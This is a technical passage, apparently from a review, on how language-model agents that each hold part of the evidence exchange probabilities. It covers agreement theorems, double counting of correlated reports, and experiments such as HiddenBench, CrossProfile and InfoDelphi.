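It isn't enough for each agent to know the other's probability. Aumann shows this with an abstract example, which can be restated with commits. One of four equally likely commits broke a test, and the proposition is that Ana wrote the faulty commit. She wrote commits 1 and 4. Agent A's check shows whether the faulty commit is among commits 1–2 or 3–4, and agent B's shows only whether it is commit 4. Each agent knows which check the other ran, but not the result. Commit 1 broke the test.

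Agent A has narrowed the fault to commits 1 and 2, so it reports 1/2. Agent B has only ruled out commit 4, so it reports 1/3. A would have reported 1/2 whatever its check had shown, so B learns nothing from the figure. But if A's check had pointed to commits 3–4, A would have inferred from B's 1/3 that commit 3 was at fault, and dropped to 0. Instead A repeats 1/2, so B learns that the fault lies in commits 1–2 and moves to 1/2 as well.

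*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that this back-and-forth always ends in agreement. It also showed that for any number of rounds, one can construct a case in which both agents repeat the same conflicting probabilities until the last round and only then agree. A debate system that stops once the confidences settle, as *SMADE-IE* does, would end such a conversation before the agents agreed.

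Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two agents who take turns announcing their current estimates need at most 1/(δε²) messages to agree to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, they need at most 1,000 messages to agree to within 0.1 with 90% probability. The bound does not depend on how much the agents know. While the chance that they differ by more than ε is above δ, each message raises the average square of an estimate by more than δε². That average cannot exceed 1, so this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times.

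An exact probability may have many digits, so Aaronson also considered two-bit messages. The sender writes "high", "low" or "medium", depending on how its estimate compares with that of an imaginary outsider who has heard the conversation but seen no evidence. The number of messages still grows only in proportion to 1/(δε²), though the proof allows for about 3,000 times as many, and Aaronson did not try to reduce that constant.

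The agents in these theorems can infer far more from a number than most programs would, because they share a prior over every possible state of the world and each knows what the other might have observed. In Aaronson's example, Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance by 2050, and Alice replies with 90%. She should then expect Bob's next figure to be 90% on average, because an ideal Bayesian would take her figure as evidence and add only what he privately knows. Agents that simply average their two figures are not following the protocol. Aaronson also gives a method that agents with limited computing power could use to imitate it, but the running time grows so fast with the required precision that he calls the method impractical.

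Even perfect agreement may be worthless. The connector agents both say 50%, both know this, and neither has any reason to revise, so their conversation ends before either type has come up. According to Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, such cases are rare. With probability 1, the agents arrive in one step at the answer they would have reached by sharing their information directly. The version with 80% of type A suggests why. Two different observations hardly ever lead to exactly the same posterior, so an exact posterior identifies the observation. This is little help to agents that round. If 51% of the connectors were type A, the agents would report 0.51 or 0.49, and a format with one decimal place would round both to 0.5.

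*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives a condition under which agreement can be trusted. The agents' observations must be substitutes, meaning that one agent's observation reduces expected squared error less for somebody who already has the other's. This must remain true however a conversation narrows the possibilities. Any protocol that brings the agents close to agreement then also brings them close to the pooled-evidence answer. The connectors violate the condition as badly as possible, because learning one type alone doesn't reduce the expected squared error at all, but learning it when you already know the other type reduces the error from 1/4 to zero.

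*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) shows how bad agreement can be without such a condition. Its agents announce the action they think best instead of a probability. The paper constructs cases where k well-chosen bits would allow a perfect decision, but the agents agree at once and earn only 2^(−k/2) of the possible reward, which is 1/32 for ten bits.

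The agents may also agree and then disagree again as they keep talking. Bedaywi and colleagues prove that the agents earn at least 2^(−k/2) if they continue until no further announcement could change anyone's choice. But reaching that point can take a number of rounds proportional to the number of possible observations, even when a few bits would have been enough. Describing what they saw would then take much less communication.

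### The weight behind a number

Aumann ends with the example of a coin whose possible biases are all equally likely at first. Two people toss it once each, and one gets heads and the other tails. Their posteriors for heads on the next toss are then 2/3 and 1/3, respectively. When they exchange these figures, each can work out the other's result, and both move to 1/2.

Now suppose that each may have tossed the coin several times and neither knows how often the other did. Three heads and a tail also give 2/3, so the same two messages can stand for quite different evidence:

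| First person reports 2/3 after | Second person reports 1/3 after | Pooled answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1 tail | 0.50 |
| 1 head | 1 head, 3 tails | 0.43 |
| 3 heads, 1 tail | 1 tail | 0.57 |

The messages omit the weight of the evidence, which the two totals of *SMADE-IE*'s Beta distribution preserve. For example, Beta(2,2) and Beta(20,20) both give heads a probability of 0.5. After four more heads, they become Beta(6,2) and Beta(24,20), which give heads probabilities of 0.75 and 0.545.

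For a coin, the two totals are a sufficient message, which lets the receiver decide as well as if it had seen all the sender's evidence. The receiver adds up the totals and subtracts the starting values it would otherwise count twice, much as corrected pooling subtracts the shared forecast. For the second row of the table, (2,1) plus (2,4) minus (1,1) gives (3,4), or a probability of 3/7.

The weight doesn't always matter, though. One agent may be at 0.5 with no sensor readings from the machine, and another at 0.5 with ten positive and ten negative ones. If the sensors are known to be 70% reliable and their errors are independent, the next positive reading moves both agents to 0.7. The coin is different because the tosses affect the proposition's probability only through the agent's estimate of the bias, and the more the agent already knows about the bias, the less it can learn from another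 toss.

Corrected pooling gives the wrong answer for the coin for the same reason. If two people each toss it once and both get heads, the rule combines their reports of 2/3 into 0.8, but the right answer is 0.75. Agents rarely know exactly how reliable a test or a website is, so many of their claims will be more like the coin than the machine.

### Asking before telling

A sender that can include evidence must still choose which evidence to include. Chu and Shen give the example of a repair manual that lists K error codes and whether each one requires a service. One agent has the manual, and another knows which code has appeared. This is the INDEX problem from communication complexity, the study of how many bits parties must exchange to compute an answer when each has only part of the information.

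If only the manual holder may send a message, and the receiver's answer must always be right, the message needs K bits. Any two of the possible manuals disagree about at least one code, so if both led to the same message, the receiver would be wrong about one of them whenever that code came up. Each of the 2^K possible manuals therefore needs its own message. Even if occasional errors are allowed, the number of bits still grows in proportion to K.

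If the other agent may ask first, it can name the code in log₂ K bits (rounded up) and get a one-bit reply. The exchange then takes 7 bits instead of 64 for a manual with 64 codes, and 11 instead of 1,024 for one with 1,024 codes. Confidence values can't replace this exchange, because if half the codes in the manual require a service, both agents put the probability at 0.5, as with the connectors.

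The agent that ran its test only once had the same difficulty. If the receiver can ask "how many times did you run it?", a short exchange solves the problem. A protocol built from triples therefore needs a second kind of message for questions, like KQML's "ask-if".

Asking requires an extra exchange, however, and saves nothing when the sender already knows what the receiver wants or when the whole table fits into one short message. The experiments that follow examine whether language models manage to exploit the advantage.

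When designers know in advance which decision the agents face, they can choose beforehand what the messages will contain. Bedaywi and colleagues prove that if some k-bit protocol achieves a certain average reward, an efficient algorithm can find a protocol that comes within δ of that reward and uses at most on the order of 4^k/δ² bits, however many observations are possible. The algorithm prepares a list of sets of observations for each agent, and the agent reports whether its own observation belongs to each set instead of sending a probability.

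These messages are in effect short true-or-false claims chosen for their relevance to the decision. To prepare them, the algorithm needs the full joint distribution of the observations and the reward for every action, which designers of real systems seldom have. The exponential growth in k also looks unavoidable, since Bedaywi and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find perfect protocols without it.

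### Claims that cannot all hold

Agents that divide up a problem often make claims about different propositions, and these claims may be inconsistent with each other even if each is reasonable. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the example of a two-party election. One agent puts the probability of a Republican win at 0.6, and another puts the probability of a Democratic win at 0.6. These add up to 1.2, but the axioms of probability require a total of 1. Someone who bought a ticket on each outcome, with these probabilities as the prices, would pay 1.20 and get back 1.00 whoever won. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

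In one of Kotawala's tests, four agents each gave a probability that a given sector would produce the largest stock market launch of a US AI startup in 2026. The sectors were infrastructure, model labs, applications and "other". No agent knew that the four outcomes covered every possibility, and their probabilities added up to 2.50.

Kotawala measures incoherence as the distance from the agents' figures to the nearest coherent set. When the outcomes are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, this distance is the gap between the figures' total and 1, divided by the square root of the number of outcomes. It is 0.2/√2 = 0.14 for the election and 1.5/2 = 0.75 for the four sectors.

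Suppose each agent makes coherent forecasts for its own propositions and the group adopts them unchanged. Kotawala proves that the combined forecasts are certain to be coherent only if no logical relation links one agent's propositions to another's. A group can avoid this problem by having every agent forecast every proposition coherently and then averaging the forecasts, because an average of coherent forecasts is also coherent. But this multiplies the number of forecasts by the number of agents and gives up the division of labour.

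Kotawala took 1,876 sets of logically related forecasting questions and distributed the questions within each set among four language models. Depending on the type of relation, the models' combined probabilities were incoherent for between 33% and 94% of the sets. Receivers that split their stakes in proportion to the raw probabilities, rather than the repaired ones, lost 0.115 nats per bet (nats are the units of log loss). The loss fell to 0.006 nats for receivers that first made the probabilities coherent themselves.

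The repair replaces the agents' figures with the nearest coherent set, which turns the election forecasts into 0.5 and 0.5. If the true probabilities satisfy the stated relations, the repaired figures are always closer to them than the originals were. But the repair does not use the agents' evidence. Suppose the first agent had put a Republican win at 0.9 and the second had put a Democratic win at 0.6. The nearest coherent figures are 0.65 and 0.35. If both agents began at even odds and their evidence is independent, corrected pooling instead puts a Republican win at 0.86. The incoherent total was a sign that the agents had different evidence and had not yet combined it, and the repair corrects the total while leaving the evidence uncombined.

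The repair also needs someone to state how the propositions are related. Kotawala tried using the language models alone, by letting them retrieve documents, telling them that their outcome was one of several exclusive ones, or having another model assemble the answers. Each attempt failed or made matters worse. A program that receives "commit X causes the failing test" at 0.8 and "commit Y causes the failing test" at 0.7 also needs to know how the claims are related. They conflict if only one commit can be the cause, but the two figures are coherent if the test fails only when both changes are present.

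## Experiments in which each agent holds part of the evidence

The theory assumes agents that compute exact probabilities and make full use of whatever they receive, but language models can fail at both. Chu and Shen also gave language models the tasks described above, with the sensors, connectors and repair manual. They distinguish three conditions for success. Sufficiency means the message format can hold the information the decision needs. Selection means the sender picks out the relevant evidence. Utilization means the receiver draws the right conclusion from what arrives. A wrong answer on an ordinary benchmark could come from a failure of any of the three. Chu and Shen know the exact Bayesian answer to every case and recorded every message, so they can usually tell where an error arose.

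### Three tasks with exact answers

The monitoring task is the one with three private sensors and a shared inspection. The compatibility task extends the connector example by requiring that the product's capacity and temperature rating also suit the order. In the lookup task, one agent has a manual with 16 or 64 error codes and another knows which code has appeared.

Most of the runs used Qwen3.5-27B and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Gemma-4-E4B, from a different model family, served as a check. Under some protocols, the agents reported probabilities and a program pooled them. Under others, they chose facts by number, and a program copied the values into a message such as "E017=1" for a final model to read, so a sender could omit a fact but not misquote it. The messages in each case could total at most 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Reasoning had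 a separate limit of 4,096 tokens per call.

For the sensors, both Qwen models gave each agent's probability correctly, and corrected pooling of these probabilities recovered the right joint answer for all 32 patterns of readings. Its average log loss was 0.440, the lowest possible and the same as when the agents forwarded their readings. Averaging the probabilities gave a loss of 0.514, and adding the log-odds without subtracting the shared inspection gave 0.560.

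For compatibility, corrected pooling gave 44 right answers out of 60 with each of the three models. When a program forwarded the specifications instead, all three models got all 60 right. The Qwen agents' probabilities were exact, so their 16 errors came from the format. Always answering "incompatible" would do about as well as pooling, since 46 of the 64 possible combinations (72%) are incompatible. The pooled probabilities still carried some information, since their log loss was 0.479, compared with about 0.59 for a forecaster who knew only how common compatible products are.

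Chu and Shen then built a task in which they could adjust the reporting loss. Each of two agents has a sensor reading and one bit of a two-bit code. Whether the bits match is a further clue to the machine's state, but neither bit is informative alone, so the agents' probabilities can't convey the clue. Nine versions of the task had theoretical losses from 0 to 0.693 nats. The theoretical loss predicted the measured penalty for pooling only when the model could do the arithmetic. With Qwen 27B, the penalty was always within 0.020 nats of the theoretical loss. With Qwen 9B, the penalty rose from 0.150 to 0.375 across three versions in which the theoretical loss fell from 0.393 to 0.074, because the model made mistakes both in its local probabilities and when it read the full evidence.

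The lookup task tested selection. These are the numbers of correct answers in 100 cases, with 64 tokens for messages, when only one agent knew the code:

| Protocol | Qwen 9B | Qwen 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Agents report probabilities, which a program pools | 52 | 52 |
| A model chooses which manual entries to send | 66 | 69 |
| A program sends as many entries as fit | 74 | 74 |
| The agent with the code asks first | 100 | 100 |

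The program could fit seven entries into a message, and the needed entry was among them in 29 cases. In the rest, the final model had to guess. The models that chose entries themselves sent fewer, an average of 2.8 for Qwen 9B and 4.9 for Qwen 27B. When both agents knew the code from the start, one message was enough for 100 right answers.

The advantage of asking first also depended on how many tokens the format used for each entry. An entry like "E017=1" takes several tokens, whereas hexadecimal notation packs four yes-or-no entries into one character. In hexadecimal, the whole 64-code manual and the query together took at most 33 tokens. On a sample of 50 cases from the two smaller manuals, sending everything and asking first both scored 50.

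A model can misread a message even when the message is complete. A manual with 1,024 codes fitted into 256 tokens in hexadecimal, but Qwen 27B misread it in 3 of 25 cases. With the same prompts and a reasoning allowance of 32,768 tokens, the model got all 25 right. Asking first had also scored 25 out of 25 with the smaller allowance. However, it replaced one model call with three, which took about eight times as much computation as the original hexadecimal run, so short messages don't necessarily reduce total computation.

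Asking first also depends on the agent sending a question. Gemma left the code out of 32 of its 50 exchanges and scored 35, compared with 37 for the program that sent what fitted. The final model answered correctly in all 16 cases where it received both the code and the right entry. Qwen 9B also sometimes sent an empty message. Across its question-and-reply and discussion runs it made 18 errors, all in cases where the code had never arrived, and in 17 of these the final model gave a probability of 0 or 1. A program could have caught such errors by checking that the necessary evidence had arrived before accepting the probability.

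In the compatibility task, Qwen 27B scored 53 out of 60 when the agents spoke in turn and 60 when they selected facts independently. This gap is weak evidence against discussion because it was largely due to the message budget. When the agents spoke in turn, the first speaker had only 21 tokens and was advised to send at most two facts, although three mattered. The same model got every missed case right when it had all the facts.

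### Records and summaries

An evidence summary can replace a list of 64 coin tosses with "32 heads in 64 tosses", and an ideal reasoner loses nothing by this. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models treat the full list and the summary alike.

They gave nine open-weight models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, one version or the other and asked for an estimate of the coin's bias. Then they added 16 new tosses and asked again. From the change in the estimate they calculated a weight, the number of new tosses that the old belief is worth:

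w = m × a/S

Here m is the number of new tosses, a is how strongly the revised estimate follows the old proportion of heads, and S is how strongly it follows the new one. An ideal reasoner gives 64 old tosses a weight of 64.

The models' weights ranged from 20 to 53 for the record and from 9 to 151 for the summary. Suppose half of the old tosses were heads and a quarter of the 16 new ones are. If we ignore the small effect of the prior, the estimate should drop from 0.50 to 0.45. A model that gives the summary a weight of 9 would lower its estimate to 0.34, and one that gives it a weight of 151 would lower it only to 0.48. All three estimates start at 0.50, so the models' first replies would not have revealed how differently they weighted the summary.

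Larger models were no closer to 64 on average. The weight also depended on how the question was worded. Qwen3-32B gave the summary a weight of 128 when asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, and 42 when asked how likely heads was on the next toss. No fixed correction could solve this, because the model gave the same summary too much weight in one case and too little in the other.

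These figures are for answers without written reasoning. When three of the models also ran with reasoning, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The weights were then between 58 and 67 for both the summary and the record, although the models used their totals even when they had miscounted. Among newer commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both versions a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record. Claude's reasoning can't be switched off, so it may also have been adding up the counts.

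The experiments used coin tosses, an unusually simple kind of evidence, and didn't cover summaries of documents or arguments. But they show that a receiver may not use the number of observations even when the claim triple includes it. It is safer to have a program add up the counts, as *SMADE-IE*'s program does with its totals, or to make the receiver write out the sum.

### Hidden profiles

In 1985, long before there were language models, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus published the experiment behind what is now called a hidden profile. In a hidden profile, the facts that every member knows favour one option, but the group's combined facts favour another. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) recount in *Consilience* that a meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) found that human groups talk much more about the facts they share than about those only one member has. These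 groups also find the right answer significantly less often than groups whose members all have every fact.

In a simple example, three agents choose between two flats. All three know both advantages of flat A, and each knows a different one of flat B's three advantages. Flat B is better by three advantages to two, but each agent knows of two for A and only one for B, so all three would vote for A.

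Confidence values could solve this problem. Suppose every advantage is independent evidence worth one unit of log-odds. Each agent then reports log-odds of 1 in favour of A, or a probability of 0.73, and averaging leaves the group at 0.73. The shared facts alone have log-odds of 2, so corrected pooling gives 3 × 1 − 2 × 2 = −1, which is a probability of 0.27 for A. The group finds the right answer without exchanging any facts, provided that somebody knows the log-odds of the shared facts alone.

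*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) turned the hidden profile into a benchmark for language models. The benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 decisions, most with four agents and three options. The agents vote, discuss the question, and vote again. Across 15 models, according to Chu and Shen, groups were right 30.1% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. Babu and colleagues report similar averages for their own set of 15 models, with 8.3% right before the discussion, 28.5% after it and 73.1% with all the facts. Random guessing would score about 33%, so the groups do worse than chance even after discussion, because the facts given to every agent mislead them.

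Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, looked for the point at which the evidence disappears. They ran HiddenBench discussions with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, then had a fresh copy of the same model make the decision from different notes. The scores are percentages of right answers:

| What the final model received | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek |
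|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 33.8 | 36.9 | 35.9 |
| The full discussion | 22.1 | 33.8 | 25.6 |
| All the facts | 70.3 | 61.5 | 89.7 |

Scores were lower with the full discussion than with nothing to read. A program that searched the messages for the private facts found at most 2.4% of them stated in full. That figure probably understates what the agents shared, because the program matched text and would have missed paraphrases. The agents were also told to write only one or two sentences, which left little room for facts. But the low scores with the full discussion suggest that little of the useful evidence came through in any form.

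This is a failure of selection, and prompting agents to state their evidence before making a recommendation partly corrected it for one model. Llama's score with the full discussion rose by 30.8 points, while Qwen's did not change detectably. A compulsory evidence field in the message format would work much like that prompt, so it might also help some models and not others.

### Which facts to pass on

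If messages have to be short, a natural rule for hidden profiles is to pass on the rarest facts first, and this worked well in HiddenBench. Imel and colleagues scripted discussions in which agents stated every fact, then limited the notes to 60% of the length needed for all the facts. Qwen was right 88.2% of the time when the notes started with the facts that the fewest agents had stated, compared with 51.3% when it used its own summary. It scored 91.3% with notes containing only the private facts and 5.6% with notes containing only the shared facts.

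But in HiddenBench the private facts are always the useful ones. Imel and colleagues therefore built CrossProfile to vary which facts are private. Each of its 60 decisions has four agents, three options and 12 facts. Five facts support the right answer. Three are decoys, which are true and relevant but favour a competing option, and four are irrelevant. Each group of facts can be shared by all the agents or divided among them, so every decision has eight versions that use exactly the same sentences.

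In one decision, a hospital must choose a scanner supplier based on price, electrical safety and speed of repairs. The right answer is the supplier with the best balance of favourable and unfavourable facts. One supporting fact is that Ostrava Clinical's engineers reach any ward within four hours, and one decoy is that its rival, Hallum Diagnostics, has passed every safety inspection.

On average across all eight versions, choosing the rarest facts was no better than choosing facts at random. Qwen scored 64.0% with the rarest facts and 64.5% with random ones. With the rarest facts, Qwen and Llama scored between 90% and 97% when the supporting facts were private and the decoys shared, as in HiddenBench, but between 18% and 40% when the decoys were private and the supporting facts shared.

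Choosing relevant facts first did better on average, at 72.6% for Qwen and 74.6% for Llama. In the version closest to a classic hidden profile, however, it scored 20 to 32 points below the rarest-first rule, depending on the model. A perfectly accurate relevance filter did about as badly, because decoys are relevant too. Accuracy depended on the balance of the remaining facts. Qwen was right 13.5% of the time when they favoured the wrong option by two, and 96.2% of the time when they favoured the right one by four or more. A helpful sender therefore needs to include evidence on both sides, which a single evidence field containing only support for the proposition won't do.

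The notes also listed the agents who had stated each fact, and these labels influenced the decision. In the classic version, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 72.8% with all the facts and the labels, but 97.2% after Imel and colleagues removed the labels. Removing them also raised Qwen's score by 14.4 points and Llama's by 13.3. Shuffling the labels among the facts at random, without changing the order of the facts, raised both of those models' scores by 12.8 points, so the original attributions had misled them. A fact with four names beside it looks as if four agents had confirmed it, even though the experimenters had given all four the same sentence. When the supporting facts were the shared ones, removing the labels lowered Qwen's score by 10.6 points.

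### A controller for the discussion

Passing on the right facts is impossible if nobody mentions them. Consilience, the system of Babu and colleagues, adds a controller that decides what kind of message the group needs next. The controller doesn't know the private facts and doesn't answer the question itself. Each round has four steps:

1. **Estimate the state of the group.** Every agent gives a probability for each possible answer. The system combines these with the transcript to calculate six quantities: the group's uncertainty, its disagreement, the repetition and new evidence in the last message, the length of the discussion, and a warning signal for early confidence without fresh evidence. A weighted sum of the six is the discussion loss, which should be low.
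2. **Propose an intervention.** The controller can challenge the leading answer, ask for an explanation of a disagreement, request a fact that nobody has mentioned, or invite a quiet agent to share its evidence. Some versions can also call the final vote. The controller may be a set of rules, a small neural network or a language model.
3. **Accept or reject the proposal.** The system tries every permitted intervention in a separate copy of the discussion. The regret of the proposal is its discussion loss minus that of the best alternative. If the regret is below a threshold, the system accepts the proposal. Otherwise it uses the intervention with the lowest loss.
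4. **Choose the speaker.** Challenges and requests for explanation go to the agent whose probabilities differ most from the group's average. Requests for evidence go to the agent that has spoken least. The same rule chooses speakers in the trial copies.

With 19 earlier discussions and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 18th smallest regret from those discussions, since 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18. If the new discussion is comparable to the earlier ones, the regret of the controller's next proposal has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than this threshold. The guarantee applies to one round at a time and covers only the discussion loss, not whether the intervention will bring the group closer to the right answer or whether the final answer will be correct.

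Babu and colleagues compared Consilience with a fixed round-robin discussion, in which agents take turns, and with agents that had all the facts but didn't talk. Averaged over 12 models on HiddenBench, round-robin groups answered correctly about 26% of the time, agents with all the facts 70%, and groups under the rule-based controller 83%. Groups under the controllers based on language models reached 80%, and those under the neural network controller 77%.

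The acceptance test seems to have contributed little to these scores. In runs without it, the rule-based controller averaged 82% on the same 12 models. The test is also an odd way to save effort, because the system has to try every intervention to calculate the regret and could then take the best one. With four agents and four interventions, these trials require at least four messages and 16 sets of revised probabilities in every round.

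The requests for evidence probably matter more. When Babu and colleagues removed one intervention at a time, accuracy fell most without the invitation to quiet agents and also fell substantially without the request for new facts. Llama's improvement under the evidence-first prompt suggests such requests could help some models even without a controller. The large advantage over round-robin discussion therefore shouldn't be credited to the control loop alone.

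Surprisingly, groups could beat agents that had all the facts. Babu and colleagues suggest that evidence is easier to use when it arrives in stages. Results from Imel and colleagues suggest another possible reason. In HiddenBench, notes with only the private facts beat notes with all the facts by 21.5 points for Qwen and 28.7 for Llama. A controller that keeps drawing out private facts may benefit from how the benchmark is built, and might do worse on the CrossProfile versions, in which the private facts are decoys.

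On a second set of tasks, about planning group travel, the best controller averaged 67%, ordinary discussion 50% and agents with all the facts 37%. The advantage over full information is therefore less likely to be specific to HiddenBench. However, the gain over ordinary discussion was much smaller, at 17 points compared with 57 on HiddenBench.

### From invented facts to real documents

In all these tasks, the experimenters wrote the facts, divided them among the agents and set the right answer, so they can trace an error to a missing fact or to a reader that misused a fact it had. But the scores don't measure how often such errors occur in real work. Nobody knows how much real evidence is like the sensors, where probabilities are enough, rather than the connectors, where they aren't. Real agents also have to find their evidence and decide whether to believe it, while the facts in these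 tasks are true and mostly fit in a sentence. CrossProfile also counts every relevant fact as equally important, although a safety failure usually matters more than a slightly higher price.

*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) used 375 yes-or-no questions about real events from Polymarket, a prediction market, each with up to 30 real documents that predated the outcome. Its system, InfoDelphi, gives the more relevant half of the documents to all three agents and divides the rest among them. Each agent sends a probability, a yes-or-no prediction and a free-text rationale, which together are close to a claim triple. The agents read each other's messages and revise their forecasts once, and then a program combines the results.

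The program averages the forecasts' log-odds, giving more weight to forecasts further from 0.5. For example, forecasts of 0.9 and 0.6 combine to 0.87. Because the result is an average, it can never be more extreme than the most extreme forecast, whereas corrected pooling can go beyond both forecasts when two agents have independent evidence for the same answer.

Li, Tao and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25. The main tests used GPT-5.4-mini:

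| Version | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.178 | 77.9% |
| All documents go to every agent | 0.193 | 75.7% |
| Three rounds instead of two | 0.196 | 75.7% |
| No exchange of messages | 0.206 | 74.1% |
| Messages without rationales | 0.211 | 70.4% |
| Ordinary debate | 0.202 | 73.9% |

The full system's score of 0.178 looks like a lucky run. Over three runs with the same model, it averaged 0.189, with a standard deviation of 0.009. The version in which every agent had all the documents scored 0.193, which is within one standard deviation of that average. The tests therefore give only weak support for the paper's main claim, that the discussion works because the documents are divided among the agents.

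The effect of the rationales is larger. Without them, accuracy was 3.7 points lower, and the exchange did no better than no exchange. Li, Tao and colleagues use a theorem from information theory to argue that exchanging only numbers can never increase what the agents' forecasts reveal about the outcome. That can't be true in general, because the sensor agents' probabilities conveyed their private readings, and pooling them produced a better forecast than any agent had alone. A more plausible explanation is that the agents couldn't reliably tell what another agent's bare 0.7 was based on, or how much of it came from documents they had already read.

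The comparison favours sending reasons with a probability. Because the rationales were unrestricted text, it does not show how much an agent could shorten them before the benefit disappeared.

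## Experiments on repeated and overlapping evidence

InfoDelphi's agents had half of their documents in common, so two forecasts of 0.7 could rest largely on the same pages. In a simpler case, five agents read one web page that raises the probability of a proposition from 0.5 to 0.7, and each sends a triple with a confidence of 0.7. A receiver that treats the triples as independent evidence and adds their log-odds gets 0.986, but the correct probability is still 0.7. Corrected pooling prevents this double counting only if the receiver knows which evidence the senders had in common.

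As with the test run and its log, the claims and confidence values alone don't show whether a second report is independent or a copy. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) calculates the minimum error that results. If two reports that are each right 70% of the time agree, and the starting odds were even, the correct confidence in their claim is 0.70 if one is a copy and 0.845 if they are independent. Any single value is therefore off by at least 0.072 in one of the two cases.

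### What several reports from one source are worth

Many reports are only partly independent. When several agents read the same memo, an error in the memo affects all of them, but each may also misread it in its own way. Combining more readings averages out the misreadings but does not correct the memo's error.

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution and every pair of reports has the same correlation ρ between its errors. A share ρ of each report's error variance is then common to all the reports, and the remaining 1 − ρ belongs to that report alone. Averaging k reports leaves the common part as it was and divides the rest by k, so the variance falls from 1 to ρ + (1 − ρ)/k. The k reports are therefore worth

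effective number = 1/(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k) = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Three reports with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 3/(1 + 2 × 0.6) = 3/2.2, or 1.36. Thirty-two such reports are worth only 1.63, and no number of them can exceed 1/0.6 = 1.67.

Bara tested the formula with a small language model that read memos about fictional companies and worked out each company's revenue. A program combined the readings into an interval that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. When the program treated the readings as independent, its intervals contained the true revenue 94.0% of the time with one reading of a memo, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 readings of the same memo. When a program used the formula, the rate stayed between 85% and 94%. With 16 readings of 16 different memos, both programs reached 92.7%, so the number of readings alone did not cause the drop.

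The program with the formula still fell short because the model tended to misread a given memo in the same way each time, with a correlation of 0.72 between its misreadings. The memo's own error gives a ρ of 0.33, which would make 32 readings worth about 2.8 independent ones. Including the shared misreadings raises ρ to about 0.81, which makes the 32 readings worth only 1.2 independent ones. Bara decided to test this refinement only after seeing the simpler formula fail, though the estimate of the correlation came from separate data.

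Comparing texts was a poor way to find copies. Bara also grouped reports by the similarity of their wording, much as the Belief Engine merges near-duplicates. Changing how the reports were written changed the average number of groups by 1.4, while a fourfold change in the number of real sources changed it by only 0.04. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), a study of duplicated news, found that programs that compare meanings rated independent reports of an event nearly as similar to the original story as rewrites were.

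### Telling the receiver to count each source once

One remedy for double counting is to tell the receiver to count each source only once. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested this instruction on 2,976 invented cases with exact answers. Each case has a hidden yes-or-no state and two sources, each of which issues three reports. Each report has a 65% chance of being right. The dependence (the correlation between the errors of two reports from the same source) is 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1.

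At a dependence of 0, the source is always right and errors enter each report independently, as in three separate measurements by one laboratory. At 1, the reports are perfect copies of a source that is right 65% of the time. At 0.6, the source is right about 69% of the time, and each report differs from it about 10% of the time.

One report that says "yes" multiplies the odds of "yes" by 0.65/0.35 = 1.86. Three "yes" reports from one source multiply the odds by 6.4 at zero dependence, by 2.2 at a dependence of 0.6, and by 1.86 at full dependence. On the log-odds scale, the factor of 2.2 is equivalent to 1.27 independent reports. The formula for normal errors gives 1.36, so it is only an approximation for yes-or-no reports.

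Four closed commercial models answered every case both with and without an instruction to use only each source's earliest report. Each prompt listed the starting probability, the reports' reliability and dependence, and which reports shared a source. Shao and colleagues measured the average squared distance between each model's probability and the exact posterior.

At zero dependence, claude-opus-5-5 and gpt-6.1-sol followed the rule to within 0.001 in all 744 cases. But without the instruction, they had been within 0.001 of the exact posterior in all but one case between them. The instruction raised their average squared error from almost zero to 0.044, a typical error of about 21 percentage points. For example, if all six reports are "yes" and the starting odds are even, the exact posterior is 0.976, but a receiver that uses one report from each source gets 0.775.

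For claude-haiku-5-5, the instruction hurt at low dependence and helped at high dependence. The last three columns give average squared errors:

| Dependence | Worth of three agreeing reports | Perfect use of the rule | Haiku without the instruction | Haiku with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.0441 | 0.0139 | 0.0434 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.0230 | 0.0185 | 0.0251 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.0123 | 0.0221 | 0.0126 |
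| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.0312 | 0.0010 |

A model that follows a rule perfectly has the rule's error instead of its own. Following the rule therefore helps only if the rule's error is smaller, and how often a model follows the rule doesn't measure either error. Opus and Sol had almost no error of their own, so the rule could only make them less accurate. Without the rule, Haiku gave three perfect copies the weight of 2.9 independent reports, so the rule helped it a great deal at full dependence, where the rule is exactly right. Haiku followed the rule about equally often at both ends of the table, in 727 and 729 of 744 cases.

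The fourth model, gpt-6-luna, became more accurate with the instruction even though it mostly did not follow it. It often repeated the starting probability, with or without the instruction. At zero dependence it matched the rule in 165 cases, but in 164 of these the rule's answer happened to equal the starting probability. Its error still fell from 0.079 to 0.065 because, when it departed from the rule, it moved on average toward the exact answer.

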